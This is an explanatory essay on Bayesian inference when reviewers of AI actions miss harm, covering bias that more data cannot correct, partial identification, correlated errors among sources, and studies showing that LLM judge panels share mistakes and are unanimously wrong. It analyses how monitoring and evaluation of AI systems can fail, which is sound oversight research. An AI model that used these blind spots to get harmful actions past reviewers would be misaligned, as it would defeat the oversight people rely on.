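*Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection* (2025) calls the exact tie Berk's paradox and illustrates it with a fair coin. The learner considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.45 or that it is 0.55, which are equally far from the truth. After 1,000 flips, the learner has about a 47% chance of being more than 99% sure of one of them. After 10,000 flips, the chance is about 82%. The gap between the number of heads and the number of tails tends to widen as the flips go on, and the learner treats it as evidence for one hypothesis over the other. Unlike in the reviewers' case, the data are accurate, and the fault lies entirely in the list of hypotheses, which leaves out a fair coin.

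Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, make the same point with hypotheses of 0.2 and 0.8. They add that the problem disappears if the learner can consider every value between the two. This works for the coin because those values include the truth, 0.5, but allowing intermediate values can make the problem worse in the case of the reviewers.

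### Finer hypotheses and nearer falsehoods

When the reviewers miss 40% of harm, a learner that chooses between harm rates of 0.02 and 0.10 still reaches the true rate, 0.10, with odds of about 15 million to 1 after 1,000 typical records. If the learner also considers a rate of 0.06, which matches the records exactly, the same 1,000 records favor 0.06 over 0.10 by about 28,000 to 1. Adding the third hypothesis improves the fit to the records but leads the learner to the wrong rate.

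The coarse list kept the learner from a false conclusion because the nearest alternative was too far from the true rate for the bias to make the learner prefer it. The table below gives the tipping point for several alternatives to the true rate of 0.10. In each case, the learner compares the alternative with the true rate and assumes that reviewers make no mistakes.

| False harm rate | Share of harm that reviewers must miss before it wins |
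|---|---|
| 0.08 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 28% |
| 0.02 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 78% |

If the learner can consider every rate, the tipping point is zero, so any consistent bias moves the final answer, but only by the size of the bias. With the coarse list, the learner gets the rate exactly right below the tipping point and is wrong by a large amount above it. For example, if the reviewers miss 60% of harm, a learner that can consider every rate settles on 0.04, while one restricted to 0.02 and 0.10 settles on 0.02, which is further from the truth.

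A crude set of hypotheses is therefore safer only if the bias happens to be smaller than the gaps between the hypotheses. The learner can't know this without some idea of the bias, and would do better to put that information in the error model.

### The direction of the error and the question asked

Missed harm can only help hypotheses that predict fewer "harmful" records. Suppose the learner is choosing between the true harm rate of 0.10 and a false rate of 0.20. With perfect reviewers, 100 typical records give odds of about 39 to 1 for the truth. If reviewers miss 40% of harm, six records in 100 are typically marked "harmful", and the odds rise to about 1,000 to 1. The reviewers' errors lead the learner to the right answer faster, but its confidence is unjustified because it has counted each missed harm as evidence that the action was harmless.

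False alarms raise the share of actions marked "harmful", which can offset the harm that reviewers miss. If reviewers miss 45% of harmful actions (m = 0.45) and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones (f = 0.05), the two errors cancel exactly when 10% of actions are harmful. If only 2% are harmful, the same reviewers will mark 6% as "harmful", three times the true figure.

Whether a bias matters also depends on what the learner is trying to find out. Suppose that two versions of an AI system do harm in 10% and 5% of their actions, and reviewers miss 40% of the harm done by each. The recorded rates are then 6% and 3%. A learner that treats these as the true rates will correctly conclude that the first version is more dangerous and does harm twice as often. But it will put the gap between them at three percentage points instead of five. And if the rule is to withdraw any version whose harm rate is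 above 8%, the learner will become certain that both can stay in use, when the first should be withdrawn.

The ranking stays correct only because the reviewers treat both versions alike. If they miss 60% of the harm done by the first version and 10% of the harm done by the second, perhaps because the first version's harm is less obvious, the recorded rates are 4% and 4.5%. The learner will eventually become certain that the more dangerous version is the safer one. This takes many records because the two rates are close, but collecting more won't correct the error.

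The theory of wrong models includes some reassuring results of this kind. Kleijn and van der Vaart's 2006 paper considers regression, in which a learner estimates the curve that links an input to the average outcome. The learner can still recover the right curve even if it wrongly assumes that the errors are normally distributed. Wu and Martin mention a similar result for exponential families, where the best-fitting member has the same mean as the real source, even if its shape is wrong.

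These results show that the learner can get the average of the data right even if it assumes the wrong scatter around that average. They do not help if the average itself is off. If an instrument reads two units too high, the learner's curve will be two units too high, whatever shape the learner assumes for the errors. In the reviewers' case, the learner recovers the mean of the records perfectly, at 0.06, but lacks the link from that mean to the harm rate.

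### Synthetic data

For example, a hospital that cannot share its patients' records might be able to share artificial records with similar statistics. To protect the patients, it adds noise to the process that generates these records, which limits how much any one patient can influence the output. This guarantee is called differential privacy. The hospital distorts the data deliberately, but not to mislead anyone, and researchers who receive the data usually want to learn about the patients, not the generator.

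In *Foundations of Bayesian Learning from Synthetic Data*, Wilde, Jewson and colleagues (2020) applied the Kullback–Leibler result to a learner that treats synthetic records as real. Such a learner will approach the hypothesis closest to the generator, which is generally different from the one closest to the real population. Wilde and colleagues also prove that an unlimited supply of synthetic records need not be better than a limited one. They call the proof trivial, since it needs only a learner whose prior is already closer to the truth than the generator is. A learner that has already collected plenty of real data could easily have such a prior.

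They then ran simulations in which the real data came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the synthetic data were real draws with added noise. The learner began with some number of real observations and then updated on more and more synthetic ones, while Wilde and colleagues measured how far its predictions were from the real distribution. Three patterns appeared:

- If the learner had few real observations, synthetic data kept improving its predictions over the whole range tested.
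- With more real observations, synthetic data helped at first and then made the predictions worse.
- With many real observations, synthetic data did harm from the start.

Similar patterns appeared when the researchers trained logistic regression, a standard classification model, on two sets of heart disease data and on synthetic patients from a neural network. The best number of synthetic records also depended heavily on how they scored the predictions. It was often different when they scored the model's probabilities than when they scored how well it ranked patients by risk. To decide when to stop adding synthetic records, they suggest testing the predictions on a small set of real data.

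Adding biased records to a small set of correct ones can reduce a learner's error at first and then increase it. Suppose a learner has 50 correctly labelled records and estimates the harm rate by pooling them with records from reviewers who miss 40% of harm. With the 50 correct records alone, its typical error (root mean square) is about 0.042, all of it due to chance. Adding about 60 biased records lowers this to 0.034, because the larger sample reduces the effect of chance by more than the bias adds. As more biased records are added, the bias outweighs this benefit and the error rises towards 0.040.

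A learner with 200 correct records can gain much less from the biased ones. Its typical error starts at 0.021 and falls to a minimum of 0.020 after it adds about 40 biased records. If it adds 10,000, its error nearly doubles to 0.039. The learner cannot tell from the posterior's width that it has passed the best stopping point, because the posterior narrows with every record added.

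## Whether the data can reveal their own bias

The learner that trusted its reviewers became certain of a false harm rate because its error model set their miss rate to zero. Treating the miss rate as unknown and estimating it together with the harm rate removes this false certainty. But verdicts from one group of reviewers cannot show how much harm the group misses, no matter how many verdicts are collected.

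As before, 10% of actions do harm, the reviewers miss 40% of it, and the learner knows that they raise no false alarms. The recorded rate is then

r = h × (1 − m) = 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06

Any two combinations of harm rate and share of harms recorded predict the same records if their products are equal. For example, a harm rate of 0.12 with half of the harms missed predicts the same records as a harm rate of 0.06 with none missed, so the harm rate is not identifiable from the records.

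### A posterior that stops narrowing

Suppose the learner starts with independent uniform priors, over 0 to 1 for the harm rate and over 0 to 0.8 for the miss rate. After enough records, it knows that r is 0.06. The harm rate must then lie between 0.06, if the reviewers miss nothing, and 0.06/0.2 = 0.30, if they miss 80%.

Some rates in this range end up more probable than others. After many records the learner knows r to within a small margin δ. At a given harm rate h, the miss rate has to be close to 1 − r/h, and the miss rates that fit the records fill an interval of width 2δ/h. Since the prior is flat, the probability left at h is proportional to that width. The limiting posterior density is therefore proportional to 1/h between 0.06 and 0.30, and zero elsewhere. It gives harm rates above 0.10 a probability of

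ln(0.30/0.10) / ln(0.30/0.06) = 0.68

The posterior standard deviation is about 0.10 after 100 records, 0.072 after 1,000 and 0.068 after 10,000. It then stays there no matter how many more records are added.

This is much better than false certainty. The learner that trusted its reviewers was sure that this version could stay in use under the rule of withdrawing any version with a harm rate above 8%, while the learner that doubts them gives an 82% probability that it should be withdrawn.

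The 68% depends heavily on the prior, though. A flat prior treats a harm rate of 50% as being as likely as one of 5%, so the learner finds a recorded rate of 6% surprisingly low and shifts towards high miss rates. If the prior instead gives equal probability to each doubling of the harm rate, from 0.1% upwards, the same unlimited supply of records leaves the probability of a harm rate above 10% at 50%.

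### Partial identification

Statisticians call a quantity partially identified when unlimited data would narrow it to a set of values but not to a single one. The economist Charles Manski did much to develop the approach of reporting the whole set rather than choosing a value from it. Kline and Tamer (2016) describe this set as capturing all the information the data contain about the quantity.

Gustafson (2011), in *On the Behaviour of Bayesian Credible Intervals in Partially Identified Models*, works out the range for the prevalence of a trait that a test misclassifies, which is the same problem as the reviewers'. His formula also allows for false alarms. If the learner considers false-alarm rates of up to 5% possible, the bottom of the range falls from 0.06 to about 0.01, because most of the "harmful" records could then be mistakes.

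The ends of the range depend on the limits that the learner puts on the error rates. If the recorded harm rate is 1% and reviewers miss 90% of harm, but the learner has ruled out miss rates above 80%, it becomes certain that the true harm rate is between 1% and 5%, when it is actually 10%.

Even when the limits are right, a 95% interval loses some of its usual meaning. Gustafson shows that, averaged over the prior, such intervals still contain the truth 95% of the time. But for any particular true values, the interval from a very large data set contains the truth either always or never. In the reviewers' case, the middle 95% of the limiting posterior runs from about 0.062 to 0.288. This interval excludes the true harm rate if the reviewers miss less than about 4% of harm or more than about 79%.

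*Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) shows that, in large samples, the Bayesian set of most probable values leaves out part of the estimated range, while the frequentist confidence set extends beyond it. Here the most probable 95% runs from 0.06 to 0.277, which excludes rates between 0.277 and 0.30 even though they fit the records perfectly. After 1,000 records, a confidence set for the whole range would run from about 0.047 to 0.38.

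Gustafson's *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models* (2011) assesses whether the shape of the posterior inside the range is useful by measuring how much density it places on the true value. In a simulated drug trial where some patients ignore their assigned treatment, the posterior placed noticeably more density there than a flat distribution over the range did. Hardly any of this improvement came from extra information in the data, which raised the density at the true value by only about 2.4%. The test also drew its true values from the same prior that the learner used. So the shape is useful to someone with a good prior, and the 68% is about as trustworthy as the assumptions about h and m used to calculate it.

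Florens and Simoni (2021) point out that Bayesian analysis needs no identifying restrictions, since a prior and a likelihood always produce a posterior. The learner therefore gets no warning when the records can provide no further information.

### Disagreement that more data cannot end

Suppose a second learner reads the same records but is sure that the reviewers miss no more than 20% of harm. It concludes that the harm rate is between 6% and 7.5%, so it becomes certain that the rate is below 8%, while the first learner still gives an 82% probability to a rate above 8%. Both expect 6% of future records to say "harmful", so no future record will favor one view over the other.

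*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that the disagreement need not be small even when both learners are nearly sure how the records arise. The following numbers adapt its example to the reviewers.

Two auditors want to know whether an AI system has a fault. The first expects 70% of records to be marked "harmful" if it does and 30% if it does not. The second expects 72% and 28%. Each is 99% sure that their own figures are accurate to within half a percentage point. Each assigns the remaining 1% to the records being uninformative, in which case every frequency of "harmful" is equally likely with or without the fault. The first starts with a probability of 1/3 that the fault exists, and the second with 2/3.

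Suppose that 70% of the records are marked "harmful". The first auditor expected this rate from a faulty system, so that auditor's probability rises from 1/3 to 99.98%. For the second auditor, 70% is outside both expected bands. The only remaining explanation is that the records are uninformative, so this auditor's probability stays at 2/3 permanently.

Before the first record arrives, each auditor expects to learn the truth and expects the other to fail. Acemoglu and colleagues prove a similar result. For any model in which people know what the signals mean, there are arbitrarily small doubts about that meaning that would leave both people nearly certain of a substantial, lasting disagreement.

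Whether a small doubt has this effect depends on its shape. Agreement survives if the probability of a surprising frequency falls off quickly, as in a normal distribution, but some disagreement remains if it falls off slowly, as a power of the distance from the expected frequency. That disagreement may be modest. With expected frequencies of 70% and 80%, even odds at the start and a power of two, the lasting gap in Acemoglu and colleagues' formula is about four percentage points. They also show that when the doubts are small enough, the two people's beliefs come close together and stay close for a long time before they separate. An auditor with a few thousand records may never see that separation.

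Some of the auditors' behaviour is sensible, though it may look odd. Acemoglu and colleagues describe inspectors who look for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be alarming, but if the inspectors found it in every building in the country, that would suggest their instruments were wrong. A learner that can doubt its instruments therefore has to stop counting each further detection as more evidence of a weapons programme at some point, and two such learners can stop at different points.

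### Whether simplicity settles the matter

When several hypotheses fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. A Bayesian learner can build this preference into its prior by halving a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit needed to write it down. The Scientist AI also relies on this preference.

A prior that favours shorter hypotheses makes the reviewer example worse. The false hypothesis, "harm rate 0.06, perfect reviewers", takes fewer words to state than the true one, "harm rate 0.10, reviewers who miss 40% of harm". If the true hypothesis is ten bits longer and each extra bit halves the prior probability, the false one starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 in its favour. Both hypotheses predict the same records, so no amount of data changes these odds.

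Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study the closely related problem of inferring what people want from what they do. A man who spends every evening in a casino may love gambling and plan his evenings well, or he may want to save money but have no self-control. The paper describes a person by a reward function, which ranks outcomes, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. Even an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation cannot rule out any reward function, because for each one some planner produces that behaviour.

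They then ask whether simplicity can pick out the right pair, measuring complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be. One describes a person who wants nothing and behaves as observed anyway. Another describes a person whose only desire is to do, at each moment, whatever they do. One can also reverse both parts of any pair. A person who wants the opposite of what we think, and pursues it as badly as possible, behaves the same way as the original, and describing this person takes only a slightly longer program.

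The same constructions give two short hypotheses about the reviewers. They may mark a random 6% of actions "harmful" without looking, in which case the records fit every harm rate, or they may write the opposite of the truth every time, in which case the records fit a harm rate of 94%.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about absurd and reversed pairs for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They argue, but do not prove, that the pair a sensible person would choose is more complex than the absurd ones, citing the untidiness of human biases and the failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple rule. They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that observation cannot supply them.

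Critics point out that the complexity of the sensible pair does not prove that anything shorter produces the same behaviour. If the behaviour comes from a planner acting on a reward function, its shortest description may go through that planner and reward function. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer than the sensible pair, because they contain the whole behaviour. Neither side has a proof, but the usual answer to the critics is that the sensible pair also has to specify which actions are mistakes, and that nobody has found a short way to extract this from behaviour.

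Critics have also objected that the argument would rule out physics. Physicists use simplicity with great success, even though one can always replace the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe with an empty initial state and a "law" that lists everything that happens. But these two theories make identical predictions, so either will do for someone who only wants predictions. Someone who wants to know the harm rate, or a person's wishes, has to choose between the hypotheses because they disagree about exactly that.

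The reversed pairs seem to be the harder problem for defenders of simplicity. Even if the true hypothesis is the shortest, it may be only a few bits shorter than its reversal. A five-bit difference gives odds of 32 to 1, which leaves a 3% chance that everything is backwards, and observation cannot lower that chance. Most people would dismiss the idea that reviewers always write the opposite of the truth, but because of what they know about reviewers.

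A preference for simpler hypotheses helps more when the data contain more than a list of verdicts. Suppose reports of leaks stop on the day the reviewers receive new guidelines. A learner that sees the dates and the guidelines can explain both the stop and its timing by a change in reviewing. If the leaks themselves had stopped, the timing would be a coincidence. The data now contain evidence of the bias, and the two hypotheses no longer predict the same data equally well.

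### Checking some of the records

The most direct way to learn the miss rate is to compare some verdicts with the truth. Suppose an auditor takes 100 actions known from other evidence to have done harm and finds that the reviewers called 40 of them harmless. The learner's 95% interval for the miss rate is then about 0.31 to 0.50. With the recorded rate fixed at 0.06, the interval for the harm rate shrinks from 0.062–0.288 to about 0.087–0.12. Halving the width of this new interval would take about 400 known harms.

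This works only if the known harms are typical of all harms, and harms often become known because they are conspicuous. Suppose conspicuous and hidden harms are equally common, and the reviewers miss 20% of the conspicuous ones and 60% of the hidden ones, or 40% overall. If 90 of the auditor's 100 cases are conspicuous, the reviewers will typically have missed about 24 of the 100. The learner will estimate a harm rate of 0.06/0.76, or 0.079. More cases from the same source would make it more certain of this wrong figure.

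A random sample avoids the problem. The auditor can draw 1,000 of the records marked "harmless" and re-examine the actions behind them. About 43 will typically turn out to have done harm. Adding these missed harms to the recorded ones gives

h = 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.043 = 0.10

with a 95% interval of roughly 0.088 to 0.112. The auditor needs no list of known harms but has to re-examine many more actions, most of them harmless. The auditor also has to be right. One who overlooks a fifth of the harms that the reviewers missed will find about 34, and the estimate drops to 0.092.

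### Two reviewers, two populations

Sometimes no one can establish the truth even for a sample. A second reviewer can then help, provided that the two make their mistakes independently. Suppose each misses 40% of harm, neither raises false alarms, and both judge every action. Each marks 6% of actions "harmful", and both mark the same action in 0.10 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6% of cases. The miss rates cancel in the ratio

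h = (0.06 × 0.06) / 0.036 = 0.10

Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

If the reviewers may also raise false alarms, there are too many unknowns. The five unknowns are the harm rate and two error rates for each reviewer. Two reviewers produce four possible pairs of verdicts, whose frequencies add up to one, so only three are free to vary. In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980), Hui and Walter solved this problem by applying both tests to two populations in which the condition is not equally common. The second population adds three free frequencies but only one unknown, its own rate of the condition, so there are six of each.

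| Design | Free frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, one population | 1 | 3 |
| Two reviewers, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Two reviewers, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three reviewers, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four reviewers, one population | 15 | 9 |

Let the populations be two versions of an AI system, A and B, with harm rates a and b. Write D₁ and D₂ for the change in each reviewer's recorded rate from A to B. Write C for the amount by which the share of actions that both mark "harmful" exceeds the product of their separate rates. Then

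C(A) / (D₁D₂) = a(1 − a) / (b − a)²

C(B) / (D₁D₂) = b(1 − b) / (b − a)²

The error rates no longer appear, leaving two equations in the two harm rates. Suppose that a = 0.10 and b = 0.30, that one reviewer misses 40% of harm with 5% false alarms, and that the other misses 20% with 10% false alarms. The left-hand sides are then 2.25 and 5.25, and the equations have two solutions: harm rates of 0.10 and 0.30, or of 0.90 and 0.70. The second solution is the familiar reversal, and the learner can reject it only by assuming that m + f is below 1 for each reviewer.

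Besides independent mistakes, the method needs the two versions to have different harm rates, since otherwise D₁ and D₂ are zero. It also needs each reviewer to have the same error rates on both versions. These two requirements may conflict, because choosing versions with very different harm rates may itself change the miss rate. In the artificial baggage search, people's miss rate was four times as high when targets were rare.

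### Several raters

With three or more raters, one population is enough to estimate each rater's error rates. Dawid and Skene described the standard method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). It starts with a rough guess at the truth for each case, such as the majority verdict, and uses it to estimate the error rates. It then uses those rates and Bayes' rule to calculate a new probability of harm for each case, and repeats the two calculations until the estimates settle.

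The method of Dawid and Skene can estimate the rate of harm far more accurately than a majority vote. Suppose 10% of actions do harm, and three independent reviewers each miss 40% of the harmful actions but raise no false alarms. At least two reviewers will catch a harmful action 64.8% of the time, so a majority vote puts the harm rate at about 6.5%, barely above the 6% from a single reviewer. About 2.2% of all actions will get three "harmful" verdicts, 4.3% will get two and 2.9% will get one. Given enough records, the method can recover the true 10% from this pattern of verdicts.

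The method assumes that each rater's error rates are the same for every case of a given true class, and that raters err independently once the truth is fixed. Users of the method also need some reason to think that the raters are right more often than wrong, which again rules out the reversed solution. Three raters are too few to test these assumptions, because there are seven unknowns and only seven frequencies. With four raters, there are six more frequencies than unknowns, so some failures of independence would show up as a poor fit. But if all the raters overlook leaks of private data, the records will look the same as if the leaks were harmless, and the model will fit perfectly however many raters there are.

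## Errors shared by many sources

If 10% of actions are harmful and two reviewers miss the same 40% of them, both mark the same 6% of actions "harmful". Estimating the harm rate from their overlap then gives (0.06 × 0.06)/0.06 = 0.06, instead of the true 0.10. The reviewers also agree about every action, which a learner could easily take as evidence that they are accurate.

### The effective number of sources

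Suppose n sources estimate the same quantity. Each source's error has an average of zero and a variance of s². The errors of any two sources have correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of the average of all the estimates is then

(s²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

With independent sources it would be s²/n. The n sources are therefore worth only

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

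independent ones. This effective number of sources comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. A thousand sources with r = 0.1 count as about ten. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r.

Jaynes, in *Probability Theory*, uses a poll about the height of the Emperor of China to illustrate the mistake of treating shared errors as independent. Suppose each of a billion people knows the height to within a metre. Dividing one metre by the square root of a billion suggests that the average of their answers would be accurate to 0.03 mm. *Causality, wisdom of the crowd and scary thoughts* (2015) calls this the Emperor's height fallacy. Almost none of these people have seen the Emperor, but they have talked about him, and their answers draw on the same folklore. If their errors had a correlation of 0.1, averaging a billion answers would be only as accurate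 as averaging ten independent ones, which is to about 30 cm. The first hundred answers would already be equivalent to 9.2 independent ones.

Jaynes adds that the answers can be causally independent without being logically independent. Nobody's answer affects anyone else's, but one person's answer still helps to predict the next. Some readers found this confusing, because gossip is itself a causal link. In the forum discussion *on the importance of systematic biases in science*, one of them pointed out that a poll about the king of Samoa would fail even if the people polled had never discussed him. They would presumably all guess the height of an ordinary man, so if the king were unusually tall, their guesses would all be too low.

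### A fault that affects every source

A low average correlation can hide a rare fault that affects every source at once. Suppose that several sources judge whether an action is safe, and that the learner starts at even odds. Normally each source is right with probability 0.8, independently of the others. But with probability 0.01 they share a fault that makes them all answer "safe" whatever the truth is. If n sources all answer "safe", the odds that the action is safe are

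(0.99 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.2ⁿ + 0.01)

A learner that assumes independence multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 for each source, and arrives at 4ⁿ.

| Sources that all answer "safe" | Odds if the learner allows for the fault | Odds if it assumes independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 2 | 13 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| 4 | 36 to 1 | 256 to 1 |
| 10 | 12 to 1 | about 1 million to 1 |
| 20 | 2.1 to 1 | about 1.1 trillion to 1 |

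After the first few answers, it is unlikely that the sources all went wrong separately. An unsafe action would then get unanimous approval mainly through the shared fault, and adding sources does not make that fault less likely. Unanimity also becomes evidence of the fault. Twenty sources that are each right 80% of the time and err independently would all approve a safe action only about 1.2% of the time, so after twenty "safe" answers the learner gives the fault a probability of 64%. If the fault is rarer, the odds that the action is safe rise higher before they fall. With a fault probability of one in 10,000, they peak at about 1,900 to 1 with seven sources.

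The effective number of sources gives little warning of this. When the action is unsafe, the sources' errors have a correlation of only 0.04, so twenty sources count as about twelve independent ones. Twelve independent sources in agreement would give odds of about 17 million to 1. As *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes, the formula describes how errors average. It does not give the reliability of a unanimous verdict.

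In this model, a single "unsafe" answer would rule out the fault and restore enormous confidence that the action is safe, which is hardly realistic. Suppose instead that each faulty source answers "safe" 95% of the time. Twenty "safe" answers out of twenty give odds of about 4 to 1 that the action is safe, and nineteen give about 16 to 1. Sixteen, the number expected from working sources if the action is safe, give about 1,600 to 1.

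### Too good to be true

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) work through several such cases in *Too good to be true*. In the first, a Roman pot found in Britain may have been made there or in Italy. A laboratory can test the pot for a trace element found in British clay, but each test has a 30% chance of error. In 1% of pots, the maker added a lot of this element, and 90% of tests on such pots are positive wherever the pot comes from. If every test is positive, the probability that the pot is British rises to about 95% after five tests and then falls back towards 50%.

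The fall is permanent only if the tests carry no information about the origin of contaminated pots. Gunn and colleagues point out that if the tests still distinguish slightly between the two origins, the probability drops for a while and then climbs towards certainty, because there is eventually enough data to make up for the tests' weakness.

Gunn and colleagues then consider police identity parades, using error rates from an experiment in which people watched a simulated crime. These witnesses failed to pick out the culprit 48% of the time. When the culprit was absent, 80% of them picked someone, so in a parade of six an innocent suspect has about a 13% chance of being chosen. They assume that 1% of parades are biased, for instance because the suspect looks different from everyone else, and that each witness at a biased parade picks the suspect with probability 0.9.

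If the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent beforehand, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses and falls to about 52% with thirteen. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues assumed these bias rates, and they suspect that the real rate is higher than 1%. They also assumed that a bias affects either all the witnesses or none, but the police might run the parade properly for some of them.

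Under ancient Jewish law, the Sanhedrin, a court that tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges, acquitted a defendant whom every judge found guilty. The Talmud's explanation is that sentencing had to wait until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. Gunn and colleagues give the rule a statistical basis, using error rates estimated for modern juries. In their model, a judge in an unbiased trial votes to convict 75% of guilty defendants and 14% of innocent ones. In a biased trial, each judge votes to convict with probability 0.95, whether or not the defendant is guilty. If 1% of trials are biased, the probability of guilt is about 59% when the judges vote unanimously to convict, 79% when one dissents and 99% when three do. Gunn and colleagues caution that the exact figures are unlikely to be right, partly because judges talk to one another.

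In Gunn and colleagues' last case, the repeated source is a computer program. Cryptographic software often needs large prime numbers, and it checks candidates with a test that accepts a non-prime at most a quarter of the time. After 64 repetitions, the chance of accepting a non-prime should be at most 2⁻¹²⁸. But a stray memory error could make the program accept every number. Gunn and colleagues estimate the chance of this at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ after a month of running, more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended risk. Repeating the test more times does not help, but error-correcting memory removes nearly all of the extra risk.

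### Witnesses of unknown reliability

So far the learner has known how accurate a working source is. When the learner doesn't know this, agreement between sources can be evidence that they are reliable. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann argue that, other things being equal, we should be more confident in the reports of independent, partially reliable sources when those reports fit together well.

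Several independent witnesses can sometimes make an implausible report more credible than a plausible one. Bovens and Hartmann discuss this in *Testimony* (2003) as "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. Suppose each witness is equally likely to be fully reliable or to name one of the suspects at random. If there are two suspects, one witness's word makes the named suspect 75% likely to be guilty. If there are 100, the figure is about 50%. If a second independent witness names the same person, the probability rises to 90% with two suspects and 99% with 100. It rises more with 100 suspects because two witnesses guessing at random would rarely pick the same person.

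The result depends on the witnesses being independent. If the second witness is just repeating the first, the probability with 100 suspects stays at about 50%, but a learner that assumes they are independent will still reach 99%. The more unusual the shared claim, the more a hidden common source can mislead such a learner.

Even agreement between independent sources doesn't always support a claim. Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, discusses formal results known as the impossibility theorems, some of them by Bovens and Hartmann. Philosophers usually take these to show that agreement between reports adds support only if each report supports the claim by itself. For example, if reviewers each mark a random 30% of actions "harmful", one reviewer's mark gives no information about an action, and neither does agreement among several reviewers.

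### How often language models make the same mistake

Language models now label and write much of the data used to train other models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) describes a common procedure in which several models compare two answers, and developers keep the example for training only if enough of the models agree on which answer is better. The procedure works best if the models make different mistakes.

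Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models chose the same wrong answer on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. One had 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the other had 349 models and 12,032 questions. On the first, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the second, which usually offers more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more of their errors, and so did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for the company.

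Models that answer wrongly can be expected to agree more often than if they chose at random, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because it was tempting. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) raises the possibility that some apparent errors come from bad questions. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will count as sharing a mistake. This could distort the figures most for the best models, which make few real mistakes.

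Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tried to separate the effect of shared errors from that of difficult questions. Nine models from seven families classified how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators for each pair. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. A simulation of independent models with the same error rates, adjusted for how much the humans disagreed about each pair, predicted that a majority vote would be right about 94% of the time. The models' actual majority vote was right 72% of the time, and differences in difficulty explained only 7% of the gap.

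Here an "error" means disagreeing with most of the annotators, which is not always a mistake when the sentences are ambiguous. But on pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models still counted as only about 2.7. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten human annotators would count as between 4.0 and 5.8 across the three sets of sentences he used.

Other studies have found a similar loss. *SynthAVE* (2026) used models to label products for online shops and checked the labels with 21 combinations of model and prompt. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. In earlier research, the correlation for human forecasters was usually between 0.1 and 0.3.

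| Study | Sources | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 |

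The tasks differ, so the rows are not a ranking, but Hossain and colleagues compared strong and weak judges on the same 400 pairs of answers. The three strong models in the table, which come from different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones doubled its effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three strong models alone, so more independence does not guarantee better answers.

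Voting only sometimes improves accuracy. The panel in *SynthAVE* did better than any of its members. In the test of Colombian law, however, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although on 98.4% of questions at least one model was right. Dawid and Skene's method, applied to Kohli's panel, was right 70.7% of the time on the main set, slightly less often than a simple majority vote, as one would expect when the reviewers' errors are not independent.

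Unanimous answers are the most worrying because a learner is likely to trust them most. Kohli's nine models all agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent models would have been wrong on about 0.02%. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight answers to each of many medical questions. On three standard tests, between 13% and 22% of the unanimous answers were wrong, and on a much harder test 79% were. In one trial, telling the models to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 unanimous answers. When given retrieved evidence against their answers, the models abandoned 14–27% of the wrong ones and 3–6% of the right ones.

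*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement between models can be a useful check on their reasoning, but not when they all share a misconception. In one example, four models calculated the energy released by a reaction and all gave the result per mole, when the expected answer was per gram. A check based on agreement cannot flag such a case.

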